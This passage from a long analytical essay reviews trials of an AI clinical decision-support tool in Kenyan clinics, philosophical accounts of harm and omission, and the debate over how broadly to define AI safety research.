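In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. Penda's own reviewers checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. Agweyu and colleagues then had trained physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, and the physicians judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because if 7.8% of the advice was harmful, fewer than one in a thousand random samples of 100 cases would contain no harmful advice. The two teams probably applied different standards, which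 is a reason not to rely on a developer's or a clinic's internal audit.

Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), although they changed their notes after only 38% of all the consultations reviewed. Follow-up found no patients who were harmed. There were also safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes in 37% of the records, and the assistant removed or reduced a risk in 118 of them. It therefore introduced about as many risks as it removed or reduced, but fewer of the risks it introduced reached the final notes.

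The harmful responses involved unsuitable medicines or overlooked diagnoses far more often than advice unsuited to the local setting. The reviewers found that 99% of all responses were in line with local guidelines, and they attributed only three of the harmful ones to cultural or local unsuitability. A doctor in London could receive the same bad advice, although London might have more people able to notice it.

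Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically and show its results by colour. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to read, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision. In early 2025 Penda gave this version to a random half of the clinicians at each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it.

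To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which clinicians had the assistant. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The assistant prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

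The effects are large for a tool that costs a few cents a visit, but there are reasons for caution. The physicians judged notes, so a tool that prompts people to write better notes could improve the score by more than it improves the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. In phone calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients seen with the assistant and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up answer.

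Training made a considerable difference. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool and some initial instruction, the reductions in errors were about 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, too small to distinguish from no effect. Many clinicians left red warnings unresolved. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches, showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and taught them to write their notes during the visit. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the assistant, for whom the software ran in the background without showing its warnings. Penda had also made the software faster during the first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

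### What happened to the patients

A stronger test followed in the same clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

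Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the assistant reduced treatment failure. One reason the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference may be that clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups; the largest supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

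The trial did not show that the assistant was useless either. The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of failures. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five per 1,000 would matter across hundreds of thousands of visits a year. In *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), from the American public broadcaster NPR, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. Two weeks of follow-up might not capture the benefit of finding such a defect early. But one case is not evidence of an average effect, and news stories are unlikely to cover alerts that waste clinicians' time.

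The other results were mixed. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant were more likely to record a suitable diagnosis and treatment plan. The assistant did not clearly change how they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or how they managed high blood pressure and malnutrition. They identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes, which the researchers think may be because the assistant flagged that some patients already had it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

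Reviewers judged 4.2% of 1,000 sampled red alerts to be somewhat or clearly unsafe. But they also judged that clinicians responded to the alerts unjustifiably in 72% of cases, and clinicians fully followed the advice only about a fifth of the time. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason why better advice did not clearly improve health.

Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the assistant. The paper calls the assistance safe in its abstract, but notes more accurately in its discussion that the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harms.

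Together with the Thai work, these results justify neither general alarm about AI in poorly resourced clinics nor a general welcome, because the same kind of tool could save a patient in one clinic and injure a patient in another, depending on who had tested it there and whether staff had the time and training to question it. Penda is an unusually favourable place for such a tool because it has electronic records, regular audits and feedback for its clinicians. A rural public clinic might benefit more, because its care has more room to improve, or suffer more harm, because nobody would notice bad advice. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study, in two districts of Rwanda, of AI support for community health workers, who often have no formal clinical training. The study is observational, so it will help to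 show whether the advice suits their work but not whether patients do better with it.

External oversight of these tools is uneven. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. An ethics committee and two county governments approved the trial, but a clinic that used a similar assistant without studying it would not have needed trial approval.

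## Unmet needs, and the difference between harm and failure to benefit

The translation tool, the benefits software and the clinical assistants all affected people, but when a tool is missing, there is no system to blame. Patients whose disease no AI can recognise, or whose language none understands, get the same care they would have had if AI had never been invented.

Such gaps are common. Numma-guhooni, the endangered Kenyan language, shows no sign of digital support, and medical tools have gaps too. In 2021, the World Health Organization first recommended software for reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but only for people aged 15 and over. That left out young children, who often can't cough up the sputum a laboratory needs. These gaps tend to last because a developer has to pay for recordings or labelled scans before training a model, and a small or poor group of users may never repay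 the cost.

Filling a gap can replace one problem with another. Google Translate did not offer Tigrinya until May 2022, and the tool Tigrinya speakers then gained could mistranslate "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Deciding whether the change harmed them requires a definition of harm.

### The counterfactual account and its troubles

The standard philosophical account of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna defends in *Harm* (2015). On this account, an event harms someone overall if they would have been better off had it not occurred. To apply it, we imagine a world as much like ours as possible except that the event doesn't happen, and ask whether the person is better off there.

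The account works well for the benefits algorithm. If the software had not made its mistake, the family would have kept its food aid, so the mistake harmed them. Whether the translation tool harmed the patient with the mistranslated prescription depends on what would have happened without it. The tool harmed the patient if the nurse would otherwise have called an interpreter, but not if she would have handed over the medicine with no instructions and the patient would have guessed the dose just as badly.

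The account classifies too many omissions as harms. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a well-known example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Any company that decides against building a diagnostic tool for a regional disease, but would otherwise have built it, is in the same position as Batman.

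Some defenders accept this result and say the first impression is mistaken. Justin Klocksiem instead distinguishes between there being harm and somebody having done harm, so the patients could suffer a harm that no company did to them. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this proposal.

The account has the opposite problem in cases of pre-emption, where it misses harms. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. On this account, the heart attack did him no harm because he would have been no better off without it, which is hard to believe. Similarly, suppose software wrongly cancels a family's food card just before a careless clerk would have cancelled it. The family would have gone hungry either way, so the account implies that the software did them no harm, and a ministry could excuse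 any bad algorithm by showing that its clerks were equally bad.

Beckers and colleagues address this with a more careful test of causation. An event can count as a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. The clerk did not in fact cancel the card. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the software's decision, the family keeps its card, so the software caused the loss.

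Their definition of harm then adds a default level of wellbeing with which to compare the outcome. An event harms someone if it leads to an outcome below the default and, on the same causal test, an alternative would have led to a better one. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so going without them is his default. If he had been Batman's caddy for years and had received a set every season, the default would be higher, and Batman would have harmed him by not giving him a set. Likewise, not tipping a waiter may harm them in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

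Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they consider it a merit that their definition shows where people disagree. It does show this, but it can't settle whether the missing tool is a harm, because anyone who thinks the patients were due a tool will choose a default that makes its absence a harm.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead, such as giving a placebo or following normal clinical policy. This is easier to apply to a decision, but Beckers and colleagues point out a flaw. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them does no harm by this definition, even if the drug they prescribe causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The flaw matters for AI because if a health ministry wrote a tool into its guidelines, using the tool would become the default and could not count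 as harming any patient.

### Rival accounts

Other philosophers change the comparison. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account with a historical baseline, on which an event harms people if it makes them worse off than they were before. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* defends the view that someone suffers harm if their wellbeing is negative or lower than before. Beckers and colleagues describe a third kind of account, on which harming someone means causing a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, whatever the alternative would have been.

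A patient with an untreated regional disease may well be in pain and getting worse, and so suffering harm by the last two accounts. But the disease caused that harm, not AI, because a tool that nobody built causes nothing in the ordinary sense. The historical baseline gives a similar answer, since the illness caused the patient's decline.

Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the counterfactual comparison but argues that only relevant alternatives should count. That restriction seems sensible for companies, which always leave many useful things undone, but it leaves open whether building a tool for one particular disease was a relevant alternative. The philosopher Ben Bradley has given up on trying to define harm, calling it a "Frankensteinian jumble" that clearer notions should replace. His advice is practical because people could agree that a patient died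 for want of a diagnosis, that a tool would have supplied it and that a company decided not to build one, and still disagree about whether to call that harm.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people would say that the company merely allowed the patients to stay ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several attempts to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. In Philippa Foot's account, a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to the injury, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to the sequence or failing to stop it. Foot thought doing harm was usually harder to justify because rights against interference are stronger than rights to help.

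James Rachels questioned whether the distinction matters. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who had planned to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Rachels thought the two men equally bad. Warren Quinn replied that letting someone die without justification can be as bad as killing someone without justification, but that killing is much harder to justify. If Quinn is right, a company's refusal to build a tool could be seriously wrong without counting as doing harm. But reasons such as cost could justify the refusal, though they would not justify poisoning someone.

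Withdrawing help is harder to classify. On Jeff McMahan's account, it counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who withdraws the help also provided it, and the help either needed more from that person or had not yet begun to work. In one of his examples, someone allows deaths by phoning their accountant to cancel a donation of a tenth of their income to save a remote village. In another, a firefighter places a net beneath a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy kills him by snatching it away.

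By McMahan's test, a company that shuts down an online translation service it has been running at its own expense allows any harm that follows, but a government that blocks the same service does harm. A company also does harm if it remotely disables software already working on a clinic's own computers, because the software needed nothing more from the company.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients. It treats 400 of them correctly without an AI tool and 750 with one. With the tool, 410 patients gain correct treatment and 60 lose it.

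| | Correct with the tool | Wrong with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 340 | 60 |
| Wrong without the tool | 410 | 190 |

A version of the tool that the developer had tested locally would have led to correct treatment for 900 patients. Whether the existing tool does harm depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Result | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, comparing totals | 350 more patients treated correctly | The totals do not show |
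| No tool, comparing each patient | 410 gain and 60 lose | The 60 |
| The locally tested version | 150 fewer treated correctly | Between 150 and 250 people |
| Correct treatment for everyone | 250 fall short | The 60 and the 190 |

Someone who looks only at total outcomes can miss harm, as Richens and colleagues show. In their example, a disease kills half of those who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, but with the second, 10% of all patients die who would have lived without it. Survival rates alone can't explain why doctors prefer the first treatment.

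If we compare each patient's outcome with what it would have been without the tool, the tool harms 60 people. It could still be well worth using.

Comparing the existing tool with the locally tested version gives a different list of losers. The existing tool leaves 250 people with the wrong treatment, and the better version would leave only 100. At least 150 of the 250 would therefore have done better with the better version, and all 250 would have if its mistakes had fallen on other people. At most 60 of these losers would have been treated correctly by the clinic without a tool, so the clinic would have failed at least 90 of them anyway. These patients are no worse off than they would have been with no tool, but the better version would have given them correct treatment. They are in much the same position as the patients in the missing tool case, although their clinic uses AI.

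The 190 may also include cases of pre-emption. If the clinic would have given a patient one harmful drug and the tool led it to give a different harmful one, there is no harm on the simple counterfactual account. There can be harm on Beckers and colleagues' account, provided that correct treatment is the default, because the tool's advice caused the injury. It is harder to blame the tool for missing a disease that the clinician would also have missed. If the baseline is patients' health before they arrived, the table can't be used to identify harm, because it doesn't show whose health got worse.

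The right baseline depends on the decision. A clinic deciding whether to switch the tool on should compare it with what the clinic does now. A developer deciding whether to release it without local testing should compare it with the version that testing would have produced, which here would have led to correct treatment for at least 150 more people.

People's reactions also depend on whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe plan was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same plan was described as 400 people dying, 22% did. An advocate can accurately present the existing tool as 350 patients gained or as 150 lost.

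### What a trial could show

Nobody running a real clinic would know the figure of 60. A trial would report about 400 correct treatments per 1,000 patients without the tool and 750 with it, but no one can observe the same patient both ways. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what such totals do reveal. For outcomes that are simply right or wrong, the limits are:

fewest who can lose = the larger of 0 and (correct without − correct with)

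most who can lose = the smaller of (correct without) and (wrong with)

The number of patients harmed here could be as low as 0, because every change could have been an improvement, or as high as 250, the number treated wrongly with the tool. Even a trial that measured the totals perfectly therefore could not distinguish a tool that harmed nobody from one that harmed a quarter of the patients.

Kallus shows that results for separate groups narrow the range of how many patients could have been harmed. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients speak a minority language, and that correct treatments fall from 100 to 60 among them while rising from 300 to 690 among the other 800. The totals are still 400 before and 750 after. But at least 40 minority-language speakers went from correct to incorrect treatment, and applying the formula to each group gives a range of 40 to 210 patients harmed across the whole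 clinic. Publishing results by language would be an easy way to find harm that an average conceals.

Even an exact count would not explain how people are harmed. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does by changing something else. In a clinic, a tool might harm some patients by giving wrong advice, and others by leading clinicians to examine people less carefully. The two effects can cancel out. The paper gives an example in which each pathway hurts half the population and helps the other half, and nobody ends up worse off overall.

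### Safety and quality in medicine

Medicine has drawn a similar boundary. *To Err is Human* (2000), an influential American report on medical errors from the Institute of Medicine, defines safety as "freedom from accidental injury". It treats safety as one of three parts of quality, along with practice in line with current medical knowledge and care that suits the individual patient.

The report also uses an older division of quality problems into misuse, overuse and underuse. Misuse means avoidable complications that keep patients from getting the full benefit of a service. Overuse means providing a service whose potential harm exceeds its possible benefit. Underuse means failing to provide a service that would have helped. The report places misuse mainly under safety, and overuse and underuse mainly under practice in line with current knowledge.

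Under this scheme, the mistranslated prescription is misuse. The screening tool also makes errors in use, which may lead to overuse, when well people get treatment, or underuse, when ill people don't. The missing tool could count as underuse if a working tool exists and a clinic fails to provide it. If nobody has invented one, there is no service to underuse. The report concedes that "the worst quality is no care at all," but it sets access to care aside, so the scheme doesn't cover patients who never reach a clinic.

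The Institute of Medicine made the division because it wanted regulators to guarantee a basic level of safety for everyone who used the health system, as they do in other industries. It thought that fitting care to individual patients would have to depend more on economic and professional incentives. It is much easier for a regulator to forbid a clinic to use a dangerous translation tool than to order someone to invent a good one.

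Many health researchers have argued that safety should include underuse. Hayward, Asch and Hogan (2005), in *Sins of omission*, reviewed the records of more than 600 patients in the American veterans' health system and argued that too little care may be the greatest threat to patient safety. The King's Fund's *Is the NHS delivering enough things right?* argues that underuse and misuse overlap, since patients are harmed when staff fail to take precautions as well as when they give the wrong drug. Nursing researchers also treat omitted care as a safety problem. *The Omission of Nursing Care in Emergency Departments* cites studies that link missed nursing tasks to falls, infections, pressure ulcers and deaths.

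These are good reasons to count some omissions as safety failures, but they don't apply to every unmet need. The patients in these studies were already in somebody's care. A nurse who doesn't turn a bedridden patient has neglected part of her job, and the resulting ulcer is an injury the hospital could have prevented. A software company in California has no such relationship with a villager whose language it has never worked on.

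Clark (2004), in *Beyond Patient Safety to Optimal Health*, discusses Steven Woolf's argument that money should go to whatever improves patients' health the most, and calls its basic premise undeniable. On that view, underuse can be the top funding priority without being a safety problem, so there is less need to stretch the word "safety" to cover it.

Keeping the categories apart does have a drawback. *Structural Inequalities in Ambulatory Care*, a review of 44 studies of care outside hospital, found 17 on access, 17 on quality and only four on patient safety. If researchers who study disadvantaged patients think mainly about access, they may overlook the injuries those patients suffer while receiving care.

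### When an absence comes closer to harm

The lack of an AI tool is hard to call a harm from AI. No system caused the patients' illness, and they are no worse off than they would have been without AI. The simple counterfactual account can count a company's decision not to build the tool as a harm, but it must then also count it as a harm when someone keeps a set of golf clubs they could have given to a friend. Cases where patients have no tool at all are also becoming less common. General-purpose chatbots will often attempt an answer in a language they barely know, and a patient who acts on a wrong answer is relying on a faulty tool.

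The conclusion changes if a tool displaces an existing service. Suppose a hospital brings in translation software that covers the country's main languages and dismisses its interpreters. Patients who speak a language the software doesn't cover no longer have anyone to interpret for them. They are worse off than they were before and than they would have been without the software, so this counts as harm on both the historical and the counterfactual baselines. The hospital's decision caused the harm, and the software was the reason for the decision.

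Failing to provide a benefit can also become a harm if people relied on a promise of it. Beckers and colleagues mention someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't, when the neighbour would otherwise have asked someone else. Similarly, a district that expects a screening tool next year may decide not to train more nurses to screen patients. If the developer then pulls out, the district has neither the tool nor the extra nurses. It also matters how firm the promise was. Google's partners said they aim to provide 6 million free eye screenings, and a clinic would have much less reason to close its own service because of that aim than because of a contract.

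The remaining possibility is that someone withholds a tool they have a duty to provide. A duty raises the default, so going without becomes a loss, as it was for Robin once he could expect his clubs. Somebody must actually have the duty, and the tool must work. Penda could fairly keep its assistant from half its clinicians during the trial because nobody yet knew whether it helped patients. A health ministry is in a weaker position if the law requires it to inform patients in a language they understand and it has paid for a working translation tool, but leaves the tool switched off in one region. It can't defend itself by saying that the region never had the tool.

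## Safety defined as preventing any harm from AI

If AI safety means preventing harm from AI, an AI failure in a poor clinic is a safety matter whenever it harms someone. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a version of this definition in which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems. The harm can be of any size and happen anywhere, at any time. Because the definition includes development, it also covers harm done before a system's release, for example to the workers who process training data.

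The definition applies to research projects, so it leaves out much of the practical work that would help in low-resource settings. A hospital that brings back its interpreters after a bad translation prevents harm from AI without doing any research. Usman's translation of a safety flyer into Hausa is hardly research either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case does extend beyond academic papers, since they also want governments to take advice from experts on every kind of AI harm.

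### The definition people state and the one they use

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to agree with the broad definition, but they argue that people in the field often act on a different one. They distinguish the concept people think they are applying (the "manifest" concept) from the one they actually apply (the "operative" concept). They quote Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. They argue that, in practice, people often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

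Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had made a related complaint in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), a letter in *Science*. They wrote that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Kirk-Giannini's own survey of the field with William D'Alessandro, *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety* (2025), starts from the broad definition but concentrates on topics such as supervising systems more capable than their designers. The stated reason is that philosophers can contribute most to such topics, so this focus is only weak evidence of a gap.

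These examples show that some people use the narrow definition, but not how many. Later studies measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of current systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same field. However, 51% of the authors in the network had published work using terms from both fields, so the divide is less sharp than the co-author figure suggests.

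Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had an AI model rate about 3,500 papers and classified 95.4% of them as not seriously engaging with the other field. This is good evidence that the two groups work separately, but weaker evidence that safety researchers reject the broad definition, since specialists in one kind of harm may have no reason to write about another.

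### Two purposes for a definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, rather than how most people use the phrase. Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering. The two judge each candidate concept by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm from AI.

The central projects in AI safety range from philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power to technical work on detecting unusual inputs to a model. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, these belong together because both aim to prevent harm. They argue that the narrow definition explains the grouping less well, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech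 and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. A definition broader than theirs would include projects unrelated to harm, and the field would lose its unity.

They apply the same test to the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each is, and recommend ways to reduce the overall risk. If calling AI safety a branch of engineering means only that it aims to prevent harm, the idea is the same as the broad definition. If it means more, AI safety must require engineering methods, which would exclude the philosophical work on power-seeking and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

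This is a good argument against a strict requirement, though few people may insist on one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a proposal by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who wanted an engineering approach partly because it could bring safety and ethics researchers together. The argument is stronger in low-resource settings. Journalists exposed the wrongful cancellations in Telangana, and a human-rights organisation exposed the flaws in Jordan's cash-aid formula. A strict engineering definition would exclude both investigations but include an engineer's study of the same software.

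The claim about unity is less convincing, because people with the same broad aim may have little to teach each other. A linguist checking medical terms in Tigrinya and a computer scientist testing whether a model deceives its supervisors both want to prevent harm, but neither would gain much from the other's methods. Safety and ethics researchers do share some problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study found that both groups work on distribution shift, with safety researchers studying whether a system's performance drops and ethics researchers studying whether it becomes less fair. Anyone testing the screening tool would need to check for both.

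To judge which definition would reduce harm the most, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways of organising the field:

| Organising definition | How the field chooses projects | Whom governments consult |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | By how much harm from AI they are expected to prevent | Experts on preventing any harm from AI |
| Narrow | By how much catastrophic harm from future AI they are expected to prevent | Experts on preventing catastrophe |
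| Engineering | By expected harm prevented, if they use engineering methods | Engineers who know how to prevent harm |

They conclude that the first definition would reduce harm most, because the other two exclude some projects and experts for reasons unrelated to how much harm they could prevent. They add that a narrow field encourages a kind of gatekeeping, in which two teams could run the same experiments on present systems but only the team that connected its results with future systems would be doing safety research. For example, a team that wanted to protect Swahili speakers and a team concerned about more capable models might both test whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili, but the narrow definition would admit only the second team's work.

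### What the definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their definition doesn't cover everything people worry about. It excludes work on who should have power over others and whether that power is legitimate. It can exclude work on explaining decisions to the people affected, if the aim is to respect them or let them object rather than to prevent future harm. It mostly excludes work on accountability, because the main purpose of accountability is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. It also excludes work on systems that help people flourish, such as new forms of political representation.

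Even this broad definition separates AI safety from AI for Good, because it excludes flourishing. Penda built its AI assistant in Nairobi to protect patients from clinicians' mistakes, which are not harm from AI, so building it was AI for Good rather than AI safety work. The same project also included AI safety research, when physicians searched the assistant's advice for harmful recommendations.

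Their paper doesn't discuss low-resource settings, so what follows applies their reasoning to cases they did not consider.

| Case | Inside the broad definition | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated prescription | Studying which medical terms the tool gets wrong | Building a tool so that more patients can read their instructions |
| Screening tool | Testing it on local patients and equipment | Using AI to extend screening to more villages |
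| Benefits algorithm | Measuring how often it drops eligible families | Repaying the family, or asking whether software should decide at all |
| Missing tool | Nothing, unless its absence is a harm from AI | Building the tool |

The first three cases involve harm from a system in use, so research on preventing them clearly belongs to AI safety. The missing tool belongs only if its absence counts as a harm and that harm comes from developing or deploying AI. A case where a hospital dismisses its interpreters because it has bought translation software meets both conditions. An advocate could also argue that a company's choice of which languages to support is part of development. But then almost every useful product a company has decided against would also count, leaving little to distinguish AI safety from AI for Good.

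The exclusion of justice matters most for the benefits algorithm. Families in Telangana who went without rations for years may be owed compensation, even if paying it would deter nobody. Helping them obtain it is not AI safety research on this definition, which therefore leaves out some of the work that people with little access to courts most need. Research on compensation could qualify if it aimed to make agencies more careful, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that accountability can help reduce harm.

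### Whether a real field would rank projects by merit

The comparison of the three arrangements is nearly circular. If a field accurately ranks projects by how much harm they prevent, restricting its choice of projects can never improve the result. But real funders rely on estimates, and some kinds of work are easier to measure than others.

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. The first would prevent 100 injuries, but its effects are hard to measure, and the funder estimates that it would prevent only 40. The second would prevent 60, and the funder estimates this correctly. A funder free to choose either will pick the second. A funder whose rules allow only the first kind of work will prevent 40 more injuries, because the rule happens to offset the error in the estimate. A different rule could just as easily lead to a worse choice. The advantage of a broad field therefore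 depends on how well its funders measure merit.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that technical work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess. A merged field might therefore undervalue research on future catastrophes and on harm in low-resource settings, where nobody may record that a patient took the wrong dose.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides evidence of what researchers find easy to study. Silva and Oduro used AI models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

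| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Involve an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly and placed most work on social bias under ethics, which partly explains their low figure for harm to people. The near-absence of evidence from deployed systems is more telling, because researchers worried about catastrophe could also learn from systems in use.

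Their results do not match the narrow definition either. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming and methods of training models to behave well made up 72%. Researchers publish much work on catastrophic risk outside conferences, so 28 is an undercount of that work. Still, conference research seems to follow what people can test on a computer more closely than either definition.

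Ethics researchers already study present harm, so their papers are a useful guide to what might happen in a broader safety field. Only 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers, about 1%, had the Global South or the legacy of colonialism as their main subject. Each paper could have only one main subject, so Silva and Oduro probably counted some studies of African languages or Indian welfare systems under other headings. Even so, the share is small enough to doubt that a broader definition of safety would bring much attention to low-resource settings without money reserved for them.

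### Classifying work by its aim

The words "aims to" also cause a problem, because they make a project's classification depend on its purpose. Suppose two teams compile identical glossaries of Tigrinya medical terms, one to stop dangerous mistranslations and the other to sell a better translation service. Under this definition, only the first team is doing AI safety research, even though both glossaries prevent the same number of wrong doses. A project that tries to prevent harm and fails also counts as safety research.

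Work that aims to prevent harm can count as safety research even if it fails, just as a failed trial of a cancer drug is still cancer research. But anyone can claim an aim. If funders favour projects labelled as safety, companies will describe ordinary product improvement as harm prevention. In low-resource languages they will often have some justification, since a model that understands Yoruba better should make fewer dangerous mistakes in it. A funder could guard against relabelling by asking what a project will measure. A plan to count dangerous mistranslations before and after the work is much better evidence of a team's aim than a mention of safety in its application.

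### Whether catastrophic risk would lose priority

Some people fear that a broad field of AI safety would neglect the worst dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. A field that ranks work by merit would still put it first if it reduced harm more than the alternatives, and would otherwise prevent more harm by spending its effort elsewhere. In an aside, they say they suspect that work on catastrophic risk will not turn out to have more merit.

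The reply is valid, but it depends on accurate ranking, and the fear is about how institutions will actually behave. The aside is unlikely to reassure anyone, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect catastrophic risk to rank lower and give no estimates to support this. A foundation that distrusted its own rankings could accept the broad definition and still reserve one share of its money for catastrophic risk and another for low-resource settings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini dismiss this option too quickly when they claim that any method of setting priorities other than expected harm reduction is likely to prevent less harm.

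Their practical recommendations are more modest and don't depend on perfect ranking. They want researchers on social harms to publish in the same places as researchers on catastrophic harms, AI companies not to have separate ethics and safety teams, and funders to consider projects that never mention catastrophe. In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious about integration. They think merging the two communities may be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because separate groups can pursue different lines of inquiry, and they recommend joint work on shared problems instead.

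### What safety researchers had published by 2023

In their earlier paper, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh approach the definition by reviewing published research. They searched two large academic databases for papers that included a term for AI, a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works.

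They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety reason for the work, or had results that applied only to one narrow use.

The 383 papers covered eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty data or unusual inputs that cause a system to fail. Many others dealt with poor monitoring or with systems whose designers had misunderstood or misstated what they should do. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included a few papers about existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh writes that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical techniques.

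Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use this result to argue against tying AI safety to existential risk. The review does show that published safety research is not all about extinction. But it provides no evidence for their worries about excluded researchers and resistance to safety measures, because a count of papers doesn't measure either one.

The review's search method also affects how broad the field appears. Searching for "robust" finds many papers on faulty data, while searching mostly peer-reviewed work misses the online forums where people discuss catastrophic risk, a limitation Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Silva and Oduro put general robustness work in a separate category, so their count of safety papers would exclude much of the review's largest group. The review is also dated, since Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers for 2023 and 1,282 for 2025.

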